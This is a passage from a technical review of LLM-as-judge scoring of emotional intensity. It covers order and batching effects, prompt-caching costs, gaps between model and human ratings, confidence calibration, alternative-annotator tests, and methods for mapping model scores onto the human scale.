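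loss = mean over d of (s₁(d) − y(d))² + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ mean over d of (sᵢ(d) − s̄(d))²

Here sᵢ(d) is the score of document d in order i, s̄(d) is its average score over the N orders, and y(d) is a target score. The part before the plus sign keeps the scores close to the targets, and the rest penalises differences between orders. Suppose a document scores 0.6 in one order and 0.8 in another. Each score is 0.1 from the average of 0.7, so the document's penalty is 0.01 before it is multiplied by the weight λ. Without the targets, the model could avoid the penalty by giving every document the same score. The targets came from the untrained model's scores, so the method needed no new human ratings.

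The table compares this method with others. Ranking quality is a standard measure of how well a method chooses and orders the ten highest-scoring documents, with a maximum of 1.

| Scorer | Ranking quality | Overlap between kept sets |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one order | 0.370 | 0.44 |
| Untrained, average of ten orders | 0.465 | 0.71 |
| Trained on targets from one order | 0.449 | 0.66 |
| Trained on targets averaged over ten orders | 0.455 | 0.74 |
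| Trained with the consistency penalty | 0.459 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4, one order | 0.468 | 0.71 |

The three trained versions rank documents almost equally well, but they differ considerably in how consistently they keep the same documents. GPT-5.4 ranks best, yet it still keeps noticeably different sets when the order changes. Again, a standard quality measure does not show that the decisions are unstable.

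Training with the penalty reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In another task, the scorer compared four responses and chose a preferred and a rejected one as training data for another model. Reordering the responses changed the chosen pair 88% of the time before this training and 66% after it. Frohmann and colleagues didn't test scores for emotional intensity, which would probably need their own training run.

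### What each remedy removes

Shuffling the texts once takes almost no effort and prevents position in the list from systematically favouring any group. This is enough for comparing the average anger of two large groups of emails, provided the shuffle mixes the groups together, but it doesn't make any particular email's score more reliable.

Repeating the batch in several orders and taking the majority verdict reduces the effects of position and order. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, the five main models still had 71 to 76% of the original changes between batches after voting over three orders, 60 to 69% after five, and 52 to 60% after nine. Many changes remain partly because the neighbours stay the same in every vote, and partly because a vote ignores how close each score was to the threshold. Even if the choice of neighbours had no effect, nine votes would leave over 40% of the changes. Averaging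 the models' probabilities over the nine orders did little better, leaving 49 to 60%.

Using a different random batch each time also averages out the effect of the neighbours. The result still won't match the score a text would get alone, because batching itself has a consistent effect. Gemma-4-E4B, for example, flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it rated them one at a time and 31% when it rated them in batches. Across the harm and grading tasks, the majority verdict of fifteen random batches differed from the single-item verdict for 8 to 18% of items. Where the two disagreed, the majority verdict matched the human label more often than the single-item verdict did in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

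Putting each text in its own prompt removes all the effects of position, order and neighbours.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle once | Systematic advantages of certain positions | Unreliable scores for individual texts | Almost none |
| Vote over several orders | Part of the effect of position and order | The effect of the neighbours | One full run per order |
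| Vote over different random batches | Part of the effect of position, order and neighbours | The consistent effect of batching | One full run per batch |
| Train for consistency | Much of the variation between orders | Some variation | A training run and access to the model's weights |
| One text per prompt | All effects of the batch | Random variation and the judge's own bias | The instructions again for every text |

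Prompt caching makes separate prompts much cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the shared opening of the prompt, called the prefix, and charges less when the next prompt starts the same way. If the instructions have S tokens, each text has L tokens, and cached tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price, the input cost per text is

cS + L for one text per prompt with caching

S/k + L for a batch of k texts without caching

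Suppose the instructions have 2,000 tokens, each text has 100, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Scoring each text separately then costs the equivalent of 2,100 input tokens per text without caching and 300 with it. Scoring texts in batches of 25 costs 180 per text without caching and 108 with it. With caching, separate prompts therefore cost about 2.8 times as much as batches. These figures exclude the output and the one-time cost of caching the instructions.

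Caching works only if all the shared instructions come before the text. According to Xie and Alanwar, cached tokens cost at most a tenth of the normal price on Anthropic's models and on OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on, but the prefix must meet a minimum of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so short instructions may not qualify. On one's own hardware, reusing the prefix takes almost no computation. Separate prompts can still be slower than batches, since Frohmann and colleagues found that batches of 20 reduced the time per query by 45%.

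Separate prompts also prevent the model from comparing texts, and comparison can improve ranking. In Korikov and colleagues' legal searches with 90 passages per query, averaging 15 scores per passage raised GPT-4o's ranking quality from 44.9 to 46.8 out of 100 when it scored each passage alone. When it scored them in newly shuffled batches of 30, averaging raised the quality from 43.8 to 51.3, with a thirtieth as many prompts. Several shuffled batches may therefore work better for finding the angriest emails in a large collection, but separate prompts are necessary if each score must depend only on its own email.

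## How far model scores are from human perception

Separate prompts and averaging can make a judge model's scores stable, but the scores may still differ from what readers perceive. Checking this requires human ratings, which also vary from person to person.

### One text, many readers

Ten people who rate the anger of a polite complaint from 0 to 10 may give scores anywhere from 3 to 9. Some of the differences come from carelessness, but careful readers can differ too. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* mentions two approaches, one that focuses on the words and one in which the reader empathises by taking on a role. A reader who focuses on the words may find the complaint courteous, while one who empathises may see a furious customer. Neither is wrong, so the complaint may have no single true score.

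It has a distribution of perceived intensities instead. If the distribution has an average of m and a standard deviation of s, the expected squared distance between a score x and a randomly chosen reader's rating is

(x − m)² + s²

Even the best possible score, the mean of readers' ratings, typically differs from an individual reader's rating by the standard deviation of those ratings. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a perfect judge will typically be 2 points away from any one reader, and improving the model can't reduce this gap.

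Researchers therefore usually compare models with the average of several readers, but the number of readers they need depends on the attribute. In *Pupil- and gaze dynamics track emotion content in naturalistic speech*, 100 people rated 101 excerpts from two talks for valence and arousal. Their average ratings had a reliability of 0.99 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but the paper's statistics imply that a single person's ratings had a reliability of only 0.49 and 0.08. In the steering study by Diallo and colleagues, the reliability of a single reader fell between 0.08 and 0.49.

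Noise in the average human rating also limits the correlation a model can reach. If the average has a reliability of R, even a perfect model should correlate with it at only about √R. With six raters who each have a reliability of 0.08, R is about 0.34 and the limit is just under 0.6. If each rater's reliability is 0.49, the limit is 0.92. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore be close to the best possible for arousal but poor for valence.

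A judge can also match the average human score without showing how much readers disagree. Suppose ten readers all give one email a 7, while another email gets five 4s and five 10s. A judge that gives both emails a 7 matches both averages but doesn't show that the second email divides its readers. Running the judge many times doesn't solve this, because the variation between runs comes from sampling, not from differences between readers.

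*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of words and images with ratings from GPT-4o and four smaller models, collected in 20 runs at a temperature of 1. For words, GPT-4o's averages correlated with the human averages at 0.89 to 0.93 for the five basic emotions tested, and at 0.79 for arousal. But every model's ratings of the same item varied less than people's did. The correlations may also overstate how well the models match human ratings, since some of the word ratings date from 1999 and could have been in the training data.

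Model ratings can correlate well with human ratings but be distributed differently. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), two models stood in for consumers and rated how likely they were to buy products, from 1 to 5. Their average ratings reached about 80% of the attainable correlation with those of real consumers. Yet the models mostly answered 3, with an occasional 2 or 4, while most real answers were 4 or 5. Prompting the models to use the top of the scale made the distribution slightly more realistic but weakened the correlation.

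### Stable scores that miss

A model judge's scores can be far from people's scores even when people agree with each other. For *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a very small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, instruction following and writing. Nine people scored the quality of each answer from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B then scored every answer three times, using a rubric with an anchor for each fifth of the scale.

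| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more self-consistent judge but the less accurate one. Disagreement between people can't explain the errors, because the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. That is very high, perhaps because many answers from such a small model are plainly wrong. The paper doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a low temperature would make high self-consistency easy.

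Subtracting 23 points from LLaMA's scores would remove the bias but leave the answers in the wrong order. A straight-line correction can explain 8% of the variance in human scores for LLaMA and 12% for Qwen (the squares of their correlations). For the writing questions alone, the correlations were 0.16 for LLaMA and 0.13 for Qwen, although each is based on just 60 answers.

The two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people, so checking one judge against the other would have overstated their agreement with people. Both judges are small, and they rated quality, so the size of the errors may not carry over to anger or formality.

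### When readers agree on the emotion and models don't

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, compared whole distributions of answers. They used 2,000 Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset, each labelled by three to five people with emotions from a list of 27, or as neutral. In a quarter of the sample all the annotators had chosen the same emotion, and in another quarter no two shared a label. Each of four models labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures.

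The researchers measured the gap between the human shares p and the model shares q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. If all the people choose anger and the model chooses anger half the time and annoyance half the time, the divergence is 0.31.

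The table includes RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on GoEmotions labels, for comparison.

| Model | All comments | Comments on which people agreed | All comments, after the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.448 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.561 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.449 |
| RoBERTa | 0.299 | 0.10 | not tested |

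Human disagreement makes the comparison harder but can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remains large where the annotators agreed. Part of it may come from the prompt, which told the models to select every emotion that applied. In the anger example, adding one plausible emotion to the one people chose is enough to produce a divergence of 0.31. The lead RoBERTa has may also be overstated, because the paper doesn't say whether the 2,000 comments were excluded from RoBERTa's training data.

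Variation in the models' labels only weakly predicted which comments people disagreed about. The entropy of the models' labels, a measure of how evenly they were spread, had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

Agreement was highest for emotions that people often name outright. The rank correlation between the human and model shares was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude and 0.51 to 0.66 for love. It was much lower for emotions that often depend on context, at 0.06 to 0.18 for realization, 0.06 to 0.13 for nervousness and 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. Anger fell in between, at 0.30 to 0.36. Three of the four models reported disapproval far too often.

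The researchers tried three corrections. The one that worked best for three of the models fitted a never-decreasing curve for each emotion to convert the model's share into the human share. It reduced the divergence by 12% for GPT and Claude and 14% for Llama, but increased it by 4% for Qwen, whose best correction reduced it by only 1%. The corrections require comments that people have already labeled, and they change how often a model reports an emotion but don't improve its understanding of the comment.

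### Separating bias, spread and correlation

Labels don't measure strength, so Inoshita and colleagues also had the models rate 2,000 EmoBank sentences from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for arousal, the closest of the three rated dimensions to intensity.

| Model | Average error | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.643 | 0.342 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.616 | 0.342 |
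| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.514 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.396 | 0.188 |

The models with the smallest errors correlate least with human ratings. Qwen's error was low because its ratings stayed near the middle, with standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.34 across the three dimensions, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people. If human ratings are roughly normal, giving every sentence the human average would produce an error of 0.38 to 0.54, so reading the sentences may have done little to reduce Qwen's error. Claude and GPT had larger errors than this baseline despite their higher correlations, which suggests their scores were shifted or too widely spread. The paper doesn't report the direction of the errors.

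An exact formula separates the three sources of error. If b is the average bias, s_J and s_H are the standard deviations of the model and human scores, and r is their correlation, the mean squared error is

b² + (s_J − s_H)² + 2 s_J s_H (1 − r)

*Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* reports all the figures needed for the formula, though for pictures instead of texts. GPT-4 and human raters scored valence on the same 0–100 scale. GPT-4's average was 41.7 and the human average was 44.5, a bias of −2.8 points. The standard deviation was 19.0 for GPT-4 and 25.2 for the human raters, and the correlation was 0.87. The three parts of the formula are therefore about 8, 38 and 124, so nearly three quarters of the squared error comes from imperfect correlation.

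The overall bias is small because larger biases in opposite directions partly cancel out. GPT-4 scored positive images 13.8 points too low on average, and images of human suffering and similar concerns 7.4 points too high. Multiplying the correlation by the ratio of the standard deviations gives a slope of 0.66, so GPT-4's score rose by about two thirds of a point for each point in the human rating. This resembles the compression found when models write to a requested level.

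The evidence is thinner for the intensity of emotion in texts. Yong and colleagues had two people and GPT-4o score emotional expressiveness from 0 to 100 with the same rubric. The average correlation was 0.752, ranging from 0.574 for sadness to 0.890 for surprise. They seem to have sampled ten replies per emotion from each of three models, which would put the 95% interval for sadness at about 0.27 to 0.77. They don't report bias or spread, so GPT-4o's scores could still be consistently too high.

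Hate speech offers a larger test with stronger models. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answer ten questions about each comment, such as how insulting or dehumanising it was. They analysed the answers with a Rasch model, which separates the comment from the rater:

log( p_k / p_(k−1) ) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability of choosing answer k, where higher answers rate the comment as more hateful. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, τ_k is the threshold for answer k, and α is how reluctant the rater is to choose higher answers. If two raters differ by 1 in α, their odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers differ by a factor of 2.7.

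The comments came out in nearly the same order whether the researchers used the models' answers or people's, with a rank correlation of 0.916. This figure pools nine models and ten questions, so a single model would probably do worse. But all nine models chose hateful answers more readily than the median person. The size of this bias also varied by question. Relative to people, the models set a much higher bar for dehumanisation, violence and genocide than for the milder questions, so subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't remove the bias.

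Choosing a better model can narrow the gap. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* compared six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with human ratings of therapy sessions. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human ratings (intraclass correlation) averaged 0.606 across nine emotion categories and was only 0.453 for fear. The best model averaged 0.743.

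### Confidence is a different question

A model can also give a confidence estimate for its score. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) tested whether these estimates are reliable. Eight models scored texts from 0 to 100 for 14 attributes and estimated the probability that each score was within a set tolerance of the human rating, such as 10 points. If the estimates are accurate, about 80 of every 100 scores given 80% confidence should fall within the tolerance.

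The researchers grouped the scores by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

gap = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of scores in group b, and n is the total. Scores can be poor even when the gap is 0. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and always gives a confidence of 20% has no gap. A model with excellent scores can also have a large gap if its stated confidence is too low. The table compares this gap with rank correlation for GPT-5-mini.

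| Attribute | Rank correlation with human ratings | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.796 | 0.316 |
| Formality | 0.746 | 0.431 |
| Offensiveness | 0.670 | 0.077 |
| Hate speech | 0.627 | 0.780 |
| Arousal | 0.455 | 0.668 |
| Politeness | 0.423 | 0.690 |
| Dominance | 0.273 | 0.624 |

GPT-5-mini ranked texts almost equally well for offensiveness and hate speech. But its confidence was fairly accurate for offensiveness and nearly useless for hate speech, so high confidence can't replace a comparison with human ratings.

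Keeping only the confident scores can move results further from those based on human labels. The researchers had GPT-5-nano rate whether sentences from US central bank minutes favoured higher or lower interest rates, then estimated how strongly this stance followed inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.086, and the model's scores gave 0.048. When the researchers kept only scores with a confidence above 90, the slope fell to 0.026. This is one dataset, but filtering by confidence could also weaken a real relationship in a study of anger.

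Standard corrections reduced the confidence gap to about 0.03, but mostly by giving nearly every score the same confidence. The corrected confidence is therefore right on average but of little help in deciding which scores to trust.

### Do people disagree just as much?

People also disagree with each other, as defenders of LLM judges often point out, but many studies test this with an unequal comparison. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, GPT-4-Turbo's labels for anger in German news articles and user comments agreed with the majority label of three people better than those people agreed with each other. A majority label is less noisy than one person's label, so this can happen even if the model is no better than a fourth person.

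The size of this advantage is easy to calculate for numerical ratings. If two readers' ratings correlate at ρ, one reader's correlation with the average of k others is

ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the correlation between two readers, ρ, is 0.4, one reader's scores will correlate at about 0.52 with the average of three others. A model exactly as good as one reader would also score 0.52 against that average, which looks better than the human figure of 0.4. Licht makes a related comparison for emotion intensity in videos. After correction for noise in the human ratings, a model's correlation was 0.831, above the estimated reliability of the human coders. But a person with a reliability of 0.7 would correlate at √0.7, or 0.84, with a noise-free average, so a model can exceed the coders' reliability and still do worse than a person.

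A fair test measures the model and a person against the same group of other people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) removes one person at a time and checks whether the model's scores or that person's are closer to the scores of those who remain. Suppose three readers give an email 6, 7 and 8, and the model gives it 8. When the reader who chose 6 is removed, the model's root mean squared distance from the other two is 0.71 and that reader's is 1.58, so the model is closer. The test repeats this for every reader over many texts, and gives the model a small allowance because it costs less. The model passes if, for at least half of the readers, it does significantly better than the allowance requires.

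In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version that works when different people rate different texts. It draws several human ratings per text, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. With three ratings per text, the default rule allows disagreement (1 − alpha) to rise by 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56. The test repeats this on resampled texts, and the model passes only if alpha stays above the limit in at least about 95% of the samples.

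Alpha among human raters was 0.60 for a set of rated summaries. Replacing one rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.65, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.54, below the limit. On a task about loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, but it fell to 0.61 or lower with every model's ratings. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt. They passed in 95 with each model's best prompt, though choosing the prompt afterwards makes passing easier. No model passed on hate speech.

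Models sometimes disagree with people no more than people disagree with each other, but this has to be tested for each task and model. The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. *Granularity paradox* compared GPT-5 with five annotators. One annotator labelled posts consistently across different lists of emotions only 60% of the time, while two others did so over 93% of the time. A model could easily be more consistent than the first annotator but less consistent than those two.

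The test is also unreliable when people hardly agree. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random answers could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. Arousal ratings as inconsistent as those in the speech study would fall below that threshold. For studies of disagreement, they propose a stricter version that also fails models that make the ratings too uniform. Most models that passed the ordinary test raised agreement, which helps when estimating the average reader's rating but can hide differences between readers.

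A model that passes can replace one reader, but not a whole panel. As in the steering study, a panel's average is much more reliable than a single reader's rating. Averaging repeated runs of the model can't make it as reliable as a panel, because the model's own bias remains.

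## Mapping model scores onto the human scale

A judge model that regularly scores too high or too low can still be useful if the user converts its scores to the human scale. To do this, the user fits a conversion rule to reference items, which are texts that both people and the model have scored. The user then applies the rule to the model's scores for new texts, without changing the model itself.

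### Three ways to fit the conversion

Suppose a model scores five emails for anger from 0 to 10 and gives them 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The average human ratings of the same emails are 3, 7, 4, 5 and 9. The model's scores are on average 2.2 points higher than the human ratings, and none is lower.

A linear correction converts model scores to the human scale with the line α + β · (model score), where α and β are chosen to minimize the squared error against the human ratings. The slope β uses the same formula as gain, with model scores in place of the requests and human ratings in place of the results. Here it is 4.6 / 2.8 = 1.64. The intercept α is the average human rating minus β times the average model score, or −7.21, so the line converts 7, 8 and 9 into 4.3, 5.9 and 7.6. It would convert a 3 into −2.3, which is off the scale, because the line was fitted only to high scores and is unreliable for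 low ones.

Isotonic regression doesn't require a straight line. Among all rules that never give a higher model score a lower corrected score, it picks the one with the smallest squared error. It starts with the average human rating for each model score, which is 5 for the 7s, 4.5 for the 8s and 9 for the 9. These averages would give the 8s a lower corrected score than the 7s, so the procedure merges the two groups and gives all four emails their common average, 4.75. The email with a model score of 9 keeps a corrected score of 9.

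Quantile matching gives the model's scores the same distribution as the human ratings. It pairs the two lists by rank, ignoring which rating belongs to which email. The human ratings, in order, are 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The two emails the model scored 7 hold the lowest two ranks, so both get 3.5, the average of 3 and 4. The two it scored 8 both get 6, the average of 5 and 7, and the 9 stays at 9.

| Correction | 7 becomes | 8 becomes | 9 becomes | Mean error | Standard deviation |
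|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| Linear | 4.3 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 1.23 |
| Isotonic | 4.75 | 4.75 | 9 | 1.0 | 1.70 |
| Quantile matching | 3.5 | 6 | 9 | 1.4 | 2.03 |

The human ratings have a standard deviation of 2.15. Isotonic regression gives the smallest error on each email but no longer separates the 7s from the 8s. Quantile matching keeps more of the spread but gives 3.5 to an email that people rated 7. These errors come from the same emails used to fit the corrections, so errors on new emails would probably be larger. With isotonic regression, for example, the value for a 9 depends on a single email.

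Ties need some care in quantile matching. The usual formula is

corrected score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

Here j is the model's score, F_J(j) is the share of model scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human rating with the same share at or below it. Applied as written, the formula converts model scores of 7, 8 and 9 into 4, 7 and 9, because it uses the top rank in each tied group. The corrected scores then average 6.2, while the human ratings average 5.6. Averaging over the tied ranks, as in the table, avoids this bias.

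### What it costs to keep the spread

The previous section split the squared error into bias, a difference in spread, and imperfect correlation. The same formula gives the cost of restoring the full human spread. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of s and correlate with the model's scores at r, the expected squared errors for two straight-line corrections are

- s²(1 − r²) for the line with the smallest error, whose corrected scores have a standard deviation of only r · s
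- 2s²(1 − r) for a line that gives the scores the full human spread

If model scores and human ratings have a correlation of 0.5, predicting the ratings by linear regression gives a mean squared error of 0.75s², where s is the standard deviation of the human ratings. Rescaling the scores to match the mean and spread of the human ratings gives an error of s², the same as giving every text the average human rating. When the correlation is below 0.5, rescaling therefore produces larger squared errors than ignoring the model. Quantile matching behaves similarly if both sets of scores are roughly normal.

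The best mapping depends on what the scores are for. A user who wants the best estimate for each email should minimise the error. Someone who wants to know what share of emails people would rate above 8 needs a realistic distribution, which quantile matching is better at producing. But quantile matching would give even random scores a realistic distribution, so the distribution is no evidence that the individual scores are right.

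### Tests of the corrections

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared these methods on five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5, mostly for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. The paper's own method, streaming quantile matching, updates the two distributions after every new reference item, so a user can start correcting scores before collecting all the human ratings.

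The table gives median results on texts held out of the fitting. The distance from the human distribution is again the Wasserstein distance, in points. I calculated the uncorrected figures from the reported improvements.

| Correction | Mean error | Distance from the human distribution | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
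| Isotonic | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

Each of the three corrections removed more than a quarter of the error, and the differences between them were small. They differed much more in how closely the distribution of scores matched the human one. Quantile matching produced the closest match, but it is designed to do that. Isotonic regression made the match slightly worse than with no correction, as expected, because it merges groups.

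The comparison may slightly favour the streaming methods. The figures seem to show each method's best result on the test texts during fitting, and isotonic regression had only one result because the researchers fitted it once. However, they report that streaming quantile matching still did better than isotonic regression when both had used all the reference items.

The dataset affected the results more than the correction method did. No correction worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every task has its own scoring criteria, so a single rule has to cover many different relationships between model and human scores. This is a reason to fit separate corrections for anger and disgust.

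A straight line also can't fit the scores of a judge that is accurate in the middle of the scale but too cautious at the ends. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a Bayesian linear correction with a more flexible neural flow. The linear correction starts from a weak assumption that the judge's scores are roughly right (α near 0 and β near 1) and updates it with the reference items.

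The flow moves each score gradually along the scale, at a speed f set by a small neural network:

dx/dt = f(x, t)

Each path starts at the model's score when t = 0 and reaches the corrected score when t = 1. Training adjusts the network so that the end points are close to the reference scores. Because the velocity f can differ along the scale, the flow can stretch one part and compress another. Two paths can't cross, so the flow keeps the texts in order.

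| Correction | Reference items | Mean error | Correlation | Mismatch with the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

Morandi recommends the linear correction for about 100 reference items and the flow for 1,000 or more. With 1,500 items, the flow did better on every measure. More data could not improve the linear correction, since 100 items were enough to determine its slope and intercept.

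The advice to use a linear fit for 100 items is less secure. The flow had the smaller error even there, so the linear fit's only advantage is its lower mismatch (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions). When Morandi repeated the linear fit 50 times with new noise and new splits of the data, its mismatch averaged 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.022. The 0.031 in the table was therefore better than the linear fit's average, and the flow's average is unknown because it ran only once.

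Morandi's test used GPT-4's scores in place of human ratings and applied a formula to them to simulate a strict judge. The formula was nonlinear, so a straight line could not fit it exactly. Subasic and colleagues tested a flow inspired by Morandi's on real judges and human ratings, and its mean error was 0.55, the same as the linear correction's. A flexible curve may add little on a five-point scale, where there are only five scores to convert.

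### When a correction hides the extremes

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used isotonic regression in a study of hospital patients in South Africa. Three judge models scored diagnoses from 1 to 5 for accuracy, the quality of the alternatives considered, reasoning and patient safety. On average, they were about one point stricter than expert doctors. The researchers had 330 expert evaluations and fitted twelve regressions, one for each judge on each of the four scores.

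This removed the average difference but also compressed the scores. On a combined measure, the score for GPT-5.1's diagnoses rose from 3.35 to 4.01, and the score for diagnoses made on the hospital wards rose from 2.50 to 3.57, which narrowed the gap from 0.85 to 0.44 points. Across all comparisons, the variation from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%, but the ten models kept the same ranking.

Bassett and colleagues attribute the compression to the scale's upper limit, since scores that are already high have little room to rise. Imperfect correlation probably contributed too. The judges' rank correlations with the experts ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and a least-squares correction shrinks the spread roughly in proportion to the correlation. For safety, where the correlation was 0.52, the corrected scores would have about half the spread of the experts' scores.

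Correcting model scores to fit the human scale can change how many cases count as dangerous. Before the correction, 10 to 18% of each model's cases scored below 2. Afterwards, only 0 to 2% scored below 2.5. The judges may have been too harsh, or the correction may have pulled the scores of real dangers toward the middle. Comparing these shares with the experts' share of low scores would help distinguish between these explanations. Similarly, someone who corrects anger scores with isotonic regression and then counts the emails above 9 may find none, even if people would rate several that high.

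### Why another model can't stand in for people

The average score of several models is a cheaper reference than human ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) tested whether agreement among models is good evidence of agreement with people. Five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people had also rated each answer. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

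| Quality | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (unsupported content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

For the two more subjective qualities, models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but models and people agreed much less. The gap was smaller for task quality, which has criteria that a rater can check.

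Shared errors can make models' scores correlate more strongly with each other than with the anger people perceive. Suppose 20% of the variance in each model's scores comes from perceived anger, 40% from an error that all the models share, and 40% from each model's own noise. Two models then correlate at 0.6, but each correlates with perceived anger at only √0.2, or 0.45. Averaging many models removes their separate noise but leaves the shared error, so the average's correlation with perceived anger never rises above √(0.2/0.6), or 0.58.

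The "geometry" in the title comes from picturing each rater's scores, after subtracting their average, as an arrow with one coordinate per text. The correlation between two raters is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so perfect agreement is 0° and no correlation is 90°. Rescaling changes an arrow's length but can't turn it toward the human arrow. When Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted the models' scores to match the human distribution, the angles on this dataset changed by at most 0.13°.

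Averaging the scores of several models improved their agreement with people. For linguistic acceptability, one model correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people, the average of five models at about 0.38, and a third person at 0.43. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would stay slightly below this human level, but they extrapolate from only five. On task quality, the five-model average did better than the third person. The comparison favours the models because it sets an average of five against one person.

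Agreement between models is therefore a poor substitute for reference ratings, particularly for something as subjective as tone.

### How many reference items

An average bias is the easiest error to estimate. Its uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of items. If the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin is about ±0.8 for 25 items and ±0.4 for 100. Estimating a slope takes more data, and estimating the ends of a curve takes even more, because few ordinary texts are extremely angry.

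Mukherjee and colleagues found that correcting a model's scores with a small set of reference items can lower their correlation with human ratings. They took two models trained to judge medical answers in three Indian languages, fitted a linear correction for each of four qualities, and calculated the correlation over all four qualities together. For the judge based on sarvam-m, the correlation was 0.136 before correction, and 0.044 after correction with 5 reference items, 0.086 with 20, 0.112 with 40 and 0.144 with 160. For the judge based on Gemma 3, even 160 items gave a slightly lower correlation than no correction.

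Mapping all the model scores onto the human scale with one upward-sloping line leaves their correlation with the human scores unchanged. Using a separate line for each of the four qualities can change the correlation, because the lines can shift the qualities relative to each other, and a line with a negative slope reverses the order of the texts on that quality. With fewer than about 40 items, the 95% range of results included zero.

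That threshold partly reflects how weak these judges were. If the true correlation is 0.13, a line fitted to 40 items will slope the wrong way about one time in five. At a correlation of 0.6, this would almost never happen even with 20 items. Forty items is therefore a reasonable warning level for weak judges, but a strong judge may need fewer items for a rough linear correction.

For the methods that Subasic and colleagues tested, a few hundred items were usually plenty. Stopping after 100 items left the median error about 9% above the best level reached, and stopping after 200 left it 5 to 6% above. These simple limits worked better than five rules for detecting when the error had stopped falling.

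### Showing reference items in the prompt

The judge's prompt can also include reference items as examples, each with its human score. These examples can change how the model evaluates a text, whereas a correction only changes the score after the model has produced it.

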